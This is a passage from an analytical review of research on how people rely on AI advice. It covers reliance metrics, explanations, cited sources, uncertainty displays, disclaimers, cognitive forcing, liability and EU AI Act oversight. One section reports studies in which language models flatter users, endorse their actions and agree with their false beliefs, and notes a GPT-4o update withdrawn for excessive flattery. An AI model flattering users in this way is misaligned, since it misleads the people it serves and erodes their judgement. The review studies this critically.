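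Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When people who saw only the AI's verdict were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 29.6% of cases (their relative AI reliance). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 71.9% of cases (their relative self-reliance) and switched in the other 28.1%. They switched almost as often to wrong advice as to right advice, which suggests that they were mostly just reluctant to change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

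For a second group, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its advice. Relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance, at 69.5%, did not change significantly. This group became slightly more accurate after seeing the advice, while the first group became slightly less accurate.

The first group's reluctance reduced its accuracy only slightly because the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time. On the full set of reviews, the AI was right 86% of the time. If people had behaved the same way on the full set, and their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would have judged about 65% of the reviews correctly, compared with 86% if they had accepted every verdict.

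Using two ratios also makes it harder to mistake persuasion for better judgement. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, meaning that people accepted more good advice and more bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but did not make people overrule the AI more often when it was wrong (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without).

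In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) define false trust as the share of answers a person judged correct that were wrong. They note that this measure can't be used alone, because people can keep it low by rejecting nearly everything. In their experiment, people judged a model's answers to science and mathematics problems that they could not solve themselves. One group read the model's reasoning, and another read arguments for and against the answer. Both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly, but the group that read the reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers and the other group accepted 68%, so the other group must have rejected more of the wrong ones. Which group did better depends on whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or to reject a right one.

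Researchers have not settled on one set of terms for reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, lists several schemes. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in a third. Two papers can therefore report opposite trends in over-reliance even if they agree on what people did.

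### Relying too often or in the wrong cases

The claims handler's results suggest both that she should rely on the AI more, because she gets fewer claims right than it would alone, and that she should rely on it less, because she accepts six of its wrong answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves this kind of contradiction by separating how often a person relies on the AI from how well she chooses when to rely on it.

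They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks one. For the claims handler, the calculation goes as follows.

| Way of deciding | Claims right, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI, the better of the two alone | 80 |
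| Choose ideally between the two answers | 90 |
| Choose ideally, but take the AI's answer only as often as she does | 88 |
| What she achieved | 76 |

She and the AI disagree on 30 claims. She takes its answer on 18 of them, or 60%, and the ideal decision-maker would take it on 20. If the AI had been right on all 18, she would have got 88 claims right. So she loses two claims by relying on the AI too little and 12 by relying on it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by the most that working together could add, which here is the ideal decision-maker's 90 minus the AI's 80, or 10. This gives 0.2 and 1.2. The total is above 1 because she gets fewer claims right than the AI does alone.

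The two losses need different remedies. Telling the claims handler that the AI is right 80% of the time might persuade her to rely on it more, but that would recover two claims at most. To recover the other 12, she needs a way to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it more than the ideal decision-maker would, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from misjudging which questions to accept the AI's advice on.

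The method can also show that an experiment had little chance of finding a benefit. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker who had the AI's answers gained almost nothing from also seeing the participants' answers. Participants could therefore hardly have beaten the AI, whatever explanations they were given.

Both methods require knowing what the person would have answered without the AI, and asking for that answer first can change the result. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made a prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the ideal level of reliance than people who saw it immediately, though they were slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. Laboratory studies that ask for a first answer may therefore make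 people's reliance look better than it is at work, where few people write their own summary before asking for one.

The ideal is also hard to calculate. The figure of 90 assumes that each claim gives some sign of whether the handler or the AI is right, but some errors may give no sign. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate. Their method is also limited because the decision-maker can only choose between two answers, whereas someone using an AI assistant can keep half of a draft and rewrite the rest.

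### How accurate the AI has to be

An AI can mislead people often and still improve their results overall. In the first study by Shaw and Nave, people solved 45.8% of reasoning puzzles alone, 71.0% when they had access to an AI that was right, and 31.5% when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of questions on which the AI is right, access makes no difference on average when

71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) = 45.8

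This gives *a* ≈ 0.36, so access raises the average score when the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. The threshold is below 50% because the AI's right answers helped people more than its wrong ones hurt them.

The calculation assumes that people behave the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, which is unlikely to stay true for long. They would probably consult a very poor assistant less once they had noticed its errors, and check a very good one less, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. If their behaviour did stay the same, the formula would give the following scores at other levels of accuracy.

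| AI's accuracy | People with access to it | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 46% | 30% |
| 50% | 51% | 46% | 50% |
| 70% | 59% | 46% | 70% |
| 90% | 67% | 46% | 90% |

People with access to the AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is between about 36% and 52%. Above that, they would score higher by copying every answer. With a 90% accurate AI, they would score 23 points lower than if they copied every answer, partly because participants in the experiment consulted the AI on only about half of the questions. The behaviour that made the experiment famous for over-reliance would mostly be under-reliance if the assistant were good.

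The break-even point rises as people get better at the task. In Shaw and Nave's third study, it works out at about 31% for people without bonuses or feedback and 53% for those with both, who solved far more puzzles on their own. These rough figures suggest that a tool that helps beginners could make experts perform worse.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Many researchers hope that people and AI working together will outperform both people alone and AI alone, which they call complementarity or synergy. To test for this, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, expressing each difference in standard deviations.

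People working with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse, by an effect size of 0.23, than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One experiment in the review used the same set-up for different tasks.

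| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the difference in accuracy between the person and the AI may also contribute. When the AI is much better than the person, it is right in most of their disagreements, so the person has few chances to correct an error and many to introduce one.

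Most of the experiments predate today's AI assistants, and about 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did better than either alone by 0.19, but that figure is based on 34 results and could be due to chance.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. That shortfall is slightly larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap.

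The pattern is hard to dismiss because results are so similar across different studies and newer tools. But only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and these may not be typical. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so new models are added late, and the agents may have misread some studies. Results also differed greatly between experiments, which the averages don't show. They were better where people and AI did different parts of the job, though the comparison can't show that dividing the work was the reason.

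Some recent experiments find synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's recommendations outperformed the better of the two working alone by about 10%. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o by itself. People also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they must have done more than copy its answers.

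Schemmer's ratios don't count that last kind of gain, in which a person and an AI are both wrong at first and reach the right answer by discussing the problem. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the related point that a person and an AI can exchange information and reach an answer that neither had proposed. This may be one of the main benefits of a chatbot, and measures designed for accepting or rejecting advice will miss it.

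### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Most experiments count reliance as appropriate when a person accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues that it is the wrong standard. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications and the AI gives the same advice on both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By that standard, a loan officer who follows the advice both times has relied appropriately once and inappropriately once, although she could not have told the cases apart.

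They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when it can be expected to do better than the person. If someone is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, even when it turns out to be wrong. By this standard, the bookkeeper who accepts every suggestion is relying appropriately if she can't spot the five errors.

A user who knows only the tool's record can do no better than follow it every time, which cannot make her more accurate than the tool. She can do better if she also knows when it fails. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who usually leave the exposure to the camera but set it themselves in snow. Schemmer and colleagues similarly distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they cannot.

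People whose outcome-graded reliance is perfect can still get poor results. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let them tell whether it is right. Both rely on it perfectly, accepting its right answers and otherwise working alone. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, while Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches 55%.

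The strategy standard is fairer to the person making the decision, who cannot know the outcome in advance. But applying it requires estimating how well the person and the tool would do on each kind of case, and the only evidence for that is outcomes. A manager should therefore not blame an employee for one wrong answer taken from a good tool, but a long run of wrong answers is evidence against the tool or the way the employee uses it.

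Neither standard works well when there is no agreed right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies how people choose between AI advisers whose recommendations and values match their own to different degrees. It cites earlier research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. For example, someone who already wants to turn down a job might accept an AI's advice to do so without noticing that the AI's reasons give no weight to her family. Counting right and wrong answers would not detect this problem.

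### Responsibility when the AI is more accurate

In a hospital or a court, somebody usually has to answer for each decision. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance by performance, but they acknowledge that people making high-stakes decisions also have a duty of oversight. That oversight can lower performance. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, and people who could overrule it were right 69% of the time. At those rates, letting doctors overrule an AI's diagnoses would mean four more errors per 100 patients.

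There are still reasons to want a doctor involved. The AI's accuracy in a trial may not hold for an unusual patient, and its rare errors may be worse than a doctor's common ones. A patient can also ask a doctor to justify a decision and hold the doctor accountable for it. But if a doctor wrongly corrects the AI and harms a patient, having a person in charge does not make up for the harm.

Fok and Weld note that where rules require human judgement but the AI performs better, explanations can bring people's results closer to the AI's because they tend to make people accept its advice. But they doubt that this amounts to meaningful oversight. A doctor persuaded to approve everything formally satisfies the rule, and she may be blamed for errors she had no realistic chance of catching.

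People can check an AI's work without deciding every case again. A doctor can confirm that the AI received the right patient's scan and look for facts it was not given, while the hospital compares a sample of the AI's diagnoses with what later happened to the patients. These checks use knowledge that the AI lacks, so they are less likely than deciding again to replace right answers with wrong ones. They do not settle who is to blame when an error gets through. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it matters ethically whether the AI's advice led a person to abandon the right answer or she would have been wrong anyway. The final decision alone does not show which happened, which is another reason to record her first answer.

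### The argument against calibrated trust as a goal

All these measures assume that people should rely on a tool according to how good it is. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) accept this assumption for well-defined problems but object to making calibrated trust the general aim. They distinguish small-world problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world problems, in which people may not know all the options or even what they want.

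Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool about distance, but she might have done better to wait, turn back or call someone with more experience. Asking whether she should have trusted the tool leaves out those choices.

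Benk and Sokol argue that calibration needs a right answer to judge the tool against, a standard that stays the same, and a fixed set of goals and options. Many real decisions lack these. Someone who asks an AI assistant whether to change careers may come to want something different during the conversation, leaving no stable goal to judge the advice against. Benk and Sokol raise the same objection to Guo and colleagues, whose calculations work only once someone has decided what counts as a good result.

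The career example supports their case better than the hiker does. Lee and See would say that the hiker's trust lacked functional specificity, because the tool was good at measuring distance but she relied on it to tell her which path was safe. Better calibration might have saved her. The career example is harder to answer this way, because the problem there is not a mistaken belief about what the tool can do.

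Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by how well the person set it up and whether she chose a suitable way of making it. They admit that this is difficult and that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success after her injury. They also offer no measure to replace the existing ones. The existing measures are adequate for much office work, where it is possible to check whether an assistant reported a cost correctly. They are of little use for judging whether the meeting should be about costs at all, a decision that an assistant also influences when it drafts the agenda.

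## Design choices that change reliance

People can lose by relying on an AI too seldom or in the wrong cases, and designers can try to reduce either loss. They can fairly easily get people to accept a tool's answers more or less often. Helping people tell right answers from wrong ones is much harder, and several designs meant to do so have mainly changed how often people accept the tool's answers.

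### Explanations

An explanation can help users check an AI's answer, but it can also persuade them to accept the answer without checking. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations that marked a route reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where following the marked route took much less effort than finding one. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less.

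Today's AI assistants explain most of their answers without being asked. These explanations support the answer but do not necessarily reflect how the model arrived at it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such explanations on 308 people. Each participant answered eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing the answer of an assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each of its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

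The first two columns of figures show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two, calculated from those results, show how many questions people would get right if they behaved the same way with assistants of different accuracy.

| Answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Score if AI is right 50% of the time | Score if AI is right 90% of the time |
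|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations raised agreement with the assistant's right answers by 11 points and with its wrong ones by nearly five. Despite the added over-reliance, these figures suggest that an explanation lowers the average score only if the assistant is right less than about 30% of the time. With a good assistant, people score higher because explanations persuade them to agree more often, not because they become better at judging its answers. They would score 90% with the better assistant by copying all its answers.

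Explanations also made people more confident and less inclined to ask follow-up questions, which are one of the easier ways to expose an error. Participants said they would ask one in about two thirds of cases when the answer came without an explanation or sources, but in just over a quarter when it came with an explanation. The drop was about as large when the answer was wrong.

An assistant could give arguments against its answer as well as for it. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted 46.9% of wrong answers when they read both sides, 58.0% when they read only the case in favour, and 54.2% when they read no explanation. People who read both sides also accepted more of the right answers than those who read no explanation. But each group had only 25 people, so these differences could be due to chance.

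The paper also overstates the harm done by other explanations. Its introduction says that showing the model's reasoning significantly increased false trust compared with showing only the answer, but its table shows that false trust was lower with the reasoning (41.9%) than without it (47.3%).

### Sources and contradictions

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources were the only addition that, on their own, raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. With sources, people spent about 11 seconds longer on a question when Theta was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. Most of the extra time therefore went to questions where people needed it, probably because some of them had found a conflict between the answer and the links.

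Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still usually answered incorrectly, but they were right more often than those who had links and ignored them (37.0% compared with 24.2%). They also took about twice as long to answer. Because participants chose whether to click, some of the difference in accuracy may be because those who did were more careful.

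The links in this experiment led to real pages that were mostly accurate. Some participants, like Seymour's Copilot users, found an answer more credible just because it had links, so a tool that cites pages that don't support its claims could do harm.

A link to a whole document also leaves the reader with much of the work of checking. If the office worker's summary linked each cost figure to the right table in the 60-page report, she could check it in seconds. This applies the finding from the mazes to text, though Kim and colleagues did not test such specific links.

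Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's explanation for the question about Brazil gave the country's population as around 213 million and South America's as around 430 million, so Brazil had about half, but it concluded that the share was over two thirds. People still agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent wrong ones. The comparison is loose because the two groups of explanations were for different questions.

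Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them. This would take almost no effort from the reader, but it would not help with the many errors that are consistent, such as a summary that wrongly says throughout that costs fell.

### Putting doubt into words

Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's internal probabilities contain useful information about which answers are wrong, but little of it reaches the reader. The obvious remedy is to state the uncertainty in the answer. Kim had tested this in an earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most of them also saw answers from an AI system, half of which were wrong. For two of the groups, half of the system's answers began with an expression of doubt.

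| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not asked |

"I'm not sure" raised accuracy by about nine points. The impersonal wording raised it by four, which could be chance.

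The researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random, so these didn't indicate which answers were wrong. People who saw "I'm not sure" did about equally well on answers with the phrase (75.7%) and without it (73.6%). The phrase seems to have made them warier of the system in general. Expressions of doubt that matched the model's actual confidence might help more, because people could focus on checking the uncertain answers. But they might also mislead people when the model is confidently wrong, since readers used to seeing doubts may take their absence as a guarantee that the answer is right.

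People who read "I'm not sure" were less keen to use the system again, and one complained that it was "very non-committal". The impersonal wording did not have this effect. Even the best-worded AI did not make people more accurate than an ordinary web search did, and people without AI were about half a minute faster per question. This is partly because the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than a current assistant would be on most questions.

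### Marking the doubtful parts

A general expression of doubt doesn't show the reader which part of an answer to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three more precise displays. The first gave a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The second split the answer into a diagram of reasoning steps and scored each step. The third shaded individual words, with darker red for words the model was less certain of. The 192 participants answered hard medical questions, and a quarter of them saw no uncertainty information.

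None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The most detailed display, the shaded words, made people agree with the AI more often (73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% with no display). This may be because an answer with a few red words looks as if somebody has already checked the rest.

People who saw the diagram, by contrast, opened links on an estimated 32% of questions instead of 56%, and ran web searches on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Since accuracy did not fall, the reduced checking could count as saved effort. But people did not finish any faster, and the scores they relied on came from the same model that wrote the answer.

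A more basic problem with shading words by probability is that a low probability means the model could easily have used another word, not that the word is likely to be wrong. A model may split its probability between "large" and "big" but assign a high probability to a false date. The researchers deliberately kept cases in which the model gave wrong answers a high probability, because real models often do. Their results are therefore a fair test of what designers can easily build now, but shading based on a better measure of doubt might work better.

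### Disclaimers and withheld answers

A disclaimer reminding people to check is the easiest design to add. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two other designs in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made sure that about half the advice was bad.

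One group saw the plain advice, and another saw it with a sentence reminding them to verify it. A third saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the final step. The table gives the results on the reasoning questions using Schemmer's two ratios, which are the share of good advice that people took up and the share of bad advice that they resisted.

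| Version of the advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and withholding the answer each made people resist more of the bad advice, but also seemed to make them accept less of the good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people do both, and it was the only change that produced a statistically significant overall improvement in appropriate reliance. But it did not significantly increase the number of correct answers, and it made no significant difference to the bean estimates.

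That is encouraging for such a simple design, but a single favourable result among several comparisons may be due to chance. The word "Verify" did not help the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Bo and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a constant warning. Their participants read the disclaimer four times, but someone who uses a chatbot at work may see it forty times a day.

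Withholding the answer, which on the bean jars meant leaving the last calculation out of the advice, had the clearest drawbacks. People given this version resisted 43% of bad advice, compared with 15% for those given the plain version, but they took up only 67% of good advice, compared with 91%. These figures count any move towards the advice as reliance. Some people presumably decided that the calculation was not worth doing. Relative to their first attempt, people also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those with the plain version.

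Users rated all three designs as less helpful than plain advice. Those who saw highlighted words also thought the advice was less accurate and felt less confident. These ratings did not reliably show whether people had used the advice well. On the reasoning questions, participants gained more confidence after following bad advice or rejecting good advice than after deciding correctly.

### Making people think before they accept

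Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can take a tool's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first. Bo and colleagues used a form of it in every group by requiring everyone to answer before seeing any advice.

The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and was right on 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it.

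| Choosing the ingredient to replace | Without AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people who received a wrong suggestion still did much worse than those who had no AI. The overall score barely changed. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. People who resisted the bad suggestions evidently resisted some good ones too. For meals, the benefit and the harm are about equal. Forcing would be worth using where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than missing a right one.

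The ratings in this experiment give only modest evidence that people dislike cognitive forcing, although later papers often cite the experiment for that claim. People found the system more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task harder, and their trust and their wish to use the system were not significantly lower. People who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

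Choosing an ingredient is unlike most office work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that research on over-reliance has mainly used multiple-choice decisions, in which each option is either right or wrong. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested tasks closer to the way people use AI assistants. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for jobs such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. In three of the five jobs, the plan had a fault, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

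Before giving a final verdict on the plan, one group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step. A second group had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest faults, and the group that considered changes missed the most. The difference between those two groups was the only reliable one. Neither clearly differed from the group that did no exercise, so the experiment is weak evidence that requiring these exercises reduced over-reliance at all.

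In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who looked for assumptions were less accurate than those who did no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues report both analyses but do not explain how to reconcile them.

The exercises did not seem to add to workload, which did not differ between the groups on a version of the NASA-TLX. In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions prompted several of them to return to source material they had skipped, as a designer would hope. One person said that imagining changes "interrupted my thought process". Participants in the main experiment found the two exercises together the most helpful, although they did not perform reliably better with both.

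Another way to make people think is to have the assistant ask questions. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, by Conner-Simons, describes a study that Valdemar Danry and Anku Rani of the MIT Media Lab presented in 2026. For four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were genuine, with and without a chatbot. The researchers compared how the chatbot had talked to people with how well those people later did alone. Guided questions were associated with better judgement afterwards, even where they slowed people down at the time. Direct answers were more likely to foster reliance, and the researchers call AI that gives them a "crutch" rather than a "coach".

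Danry describes this as a trade-off "between speed and effort". A chatbot that asks questions suits somebody who wants to learn to recognise false news. An office worker who needs cost figures for a meeting in half an hour would reasonably be annoyed if an assistant asked her to guess them. The link between questions and later success is also an association in a small study, so it may partly reflect which people drew the chatbot into asking questions.

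### Flattery and warmth

An assistant's manner can affect trust even when the content of its answers stays the same. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments with 1,604 people on personal conflicts, those who received flattering answers became surer they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

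Making a chatbot warmer can also make it less accurate. In 2025, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained several language models to sound warmer and found that the models then made more factual errors. The models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. If warmth also increases trust, as seemed to happen with the supposedly caring chatbot in Pataranutaporn's experiment, it leads people to put more trust in a less accurate tool.

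In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Sun and Wang found that users trusted an assistant more when it shifted its opinion towards theirs in a neutral manner, but saw it as less authentic when it also complimented them. Neutral agreement may therefore mislead users more, because it does not look like flattery.

These experiments measured trust and people's willingness to return, not whether they check less at work. Palod and colleagues provide a hint about checking. When people found the model's reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of its answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Feeling helped was therefore a poor reason to accept an answer. An assistant trained to leave everybody satisfied would also remove dissatisfaction, which was a fairly good reason to doubt an answer.

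### Will sellers of effort-saving tools add friction?

Designs like these might not reach the products. Companies sell the tools by promising less effort, but friction adds effort and users dislike it, so a company that wants to keep its customers may leave it out.

Office tools are sold as saving effort, but employers usually pay for them, not the people who use them. Employers also pay for the time that colleagues spend on errors the user let through. A firm buying thousands of licences therefore has a reason to want a tool that takes more effort to use than its staff would choose, provided it knows what those errors cost.

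The effort that friction adds varies widely. Working out a withheld answer nearly doubled the time people spent on advice about the bean jars. The disclaimer added hardly any time, and neither Buçinca's participants nor Ghosh's found the work more demanding with cognitive forcing. Quicker checks also save effort for the people who would have checked anyway.

Users like some features that might make them more careful. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people rated a correct answer with sources 4.90 out of 7 as a basis for acting, compared with 2.56 for a correct answer alone, and some were frustrated when there were no links. Sellers therefore have a commercial reason to provide sources, and many assistants do. But most participants liked the links without opening any, so a seller gains nearly as much from links that look good as from links that support the answer.

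There is most reason to doubt that companies will keep a helpful design when it makes their tool seem less capable. Adding "I'm not sure" to a tool's answers improved people's own answers but made them less keen to use the tool. A company that chose between versions by asking users which they preferred would drop the phrase. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it flattered users too much. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The episode shows the pressure to please users, but also a limit to it, since the flattery became obvious enough to embarrass OpenAI.

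Tools that prevent mistakes should get more repeat business, but only if customers notice the mistakes. A programmer whose code crashes may well change tools, but an office worker who never discovers that a summary missed rising costs at four sites has no reason to complain, and will remember that the summary took ten seconds.

Liability has so far fallen mostly on the people and firms that use the tools. The New York lawyers who filed invented cases paid the fine themselves, and Deloitte repaid part of its fee. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. Such rulings give firms that offer chatbots to the public a reason to demand more careful ones.

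A new EU directive on product liability, which member states are due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes it easier to claim compensation from its maker. It covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a business decision based on a wrong figure, so it puts little pressure on the makers of office tools.

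Liability may also encourage the wrong design. A disclaimer lets a seller argue that it warned the user, slows almost nobody down and hardly affects sales. The only evidence that disclaimers change behaviour is one good result on two reasoning questions. Sellers will probably add sources and disclaimers with little prompting, but leave out expressions of doubt and delays unless an employer or a regulator asks for them. They have the knowledge to go further, since three of the four people who ran Ghosh's experiment worked at Microsoft Research.

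### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for marking exams, assessing people's credit and selecting job applicants, which covers most tools that rank CVs. They also include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An assistant that summarises reports is not normally high-risk.

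The provider of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

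The Act originally required Article 14 to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Whether the duties already bind a provider depends on that amendment.

Making people aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough on its own to prevent overreliance. Teaching the students in Skitka's study about the bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error it causes. The doctors in Pakistan did worse when given faulty advice, even though they had taken a course on evaluating AI output.

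Awareness is only one item on Article 14's list. The power to overrule a system matters more than a warning about it, but people can fail to use that power or use it on the wrong cases. For identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally goes further and requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because pairs in Skitka's simulator who shared a screen did no better than people working alone.

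The main weakness is that a provider could meet the awareness requirement with a page in the manual or a training slide, and nobody would know whether it had changed anything. An employer could find out by adding CVs with known faults to the ones its recruiters assess, showing the tool's wrong ranking with each, and counting how many the recruiters catch. The test would also need cases in which the tool is right.

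## Skill loss after long reliance

A recruiter can correct a tool's bad ranking only if she can still judge a CV herself, and she may lose that ability if the tool does most of the judging. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, raised this problem among operators of automated industrial plants. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which often includes taking over when the automation fails. But operators had learned to run the plant by doing the routine work that the automation now does.

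### Bainbridge's argument

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people the cases it cannot handle, including its own failures.
2. Handling those cases takes skill and a good knowledge of the process.
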